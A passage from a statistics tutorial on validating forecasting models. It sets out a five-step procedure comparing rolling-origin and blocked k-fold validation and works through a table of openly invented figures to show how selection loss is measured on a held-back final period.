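The scheme prevents leakage, but it validates only on claims that settle in the next interval, and these are not typical of the claims still open at the final origin. The open claims include the slowest to settle, which in some of the simulated data are also the largest. Hyperparameters that work well on quick claims may therefore work less well on slow ones. Any scheme that requires known final costs will have the same problem.

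### A decision procedure

These steps combine the splits into a check that works for most forecasting tasks.

1. **Write down the real task.** Record the horizon, the retraining schedule and the information available at the origin, then build every validation forecast the same way. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses averages over the whole current day. It cannot run before midnight, so people who work from nine to five will in effect get a same-day forecast.
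2. **Set aside a final period.** It should cover several forecast horizons and, if possible, a full season. Do not use it to choose anything.
3. **Run rolling-origin validation on the rest.** Remove h + s − 2 rows before each test block, and start once the training set is large enough for the biggest candidate. If the series is too short for this, use blocked k-fold with gaps. Random k-fold is an option for one-step models based only on lags, if the series is stationary and the residuals pass the test for serial correlation.
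4. **Rank the candidates again with a second scheme.** If blocked k-fold and rolling-origin validation agree on the winner, the choice does not depend on the weaknesses of either. If a flexible candidate does much better under blocked k-fold, suspect leakage or drift. If a large model does badly only in the early rounds of rolling-origin validation, suspect small training sets.
5. **Measure the selection loss.** Refit all the candidates on the data before the final period, or at least each scheme's winner, and compare their errors on it.

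Invented figures for three candidates show how the last two steps work.

| Candidate | Rolling-origin | Blocked k-fold | Final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day average | 10.4 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| 28-day average | **10.1** | 10.0 | **10.5** |
| Deep tree with the date as an input | 11.6 | **8.2** | 12.9 |

The two schemes give different results for the tree. In the final period, rolling-origin validation has a selection loss of zero, and blocked k-fold has a loss of 2.4, or 23%. Blocked k-fold also scored the tree 4.7 too low. The two averages differ by only 0.3, which could easily be chance in a short final period, so the difference is weak evidence of which average is better.

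If an analyst switches candidates because of results from the final period, that period becomes another validation set, and a fair test requires new data. Otherwise, the last step is to refit the chosen candidate on all the data, including the final period, and record its errors as outcomes arrive.
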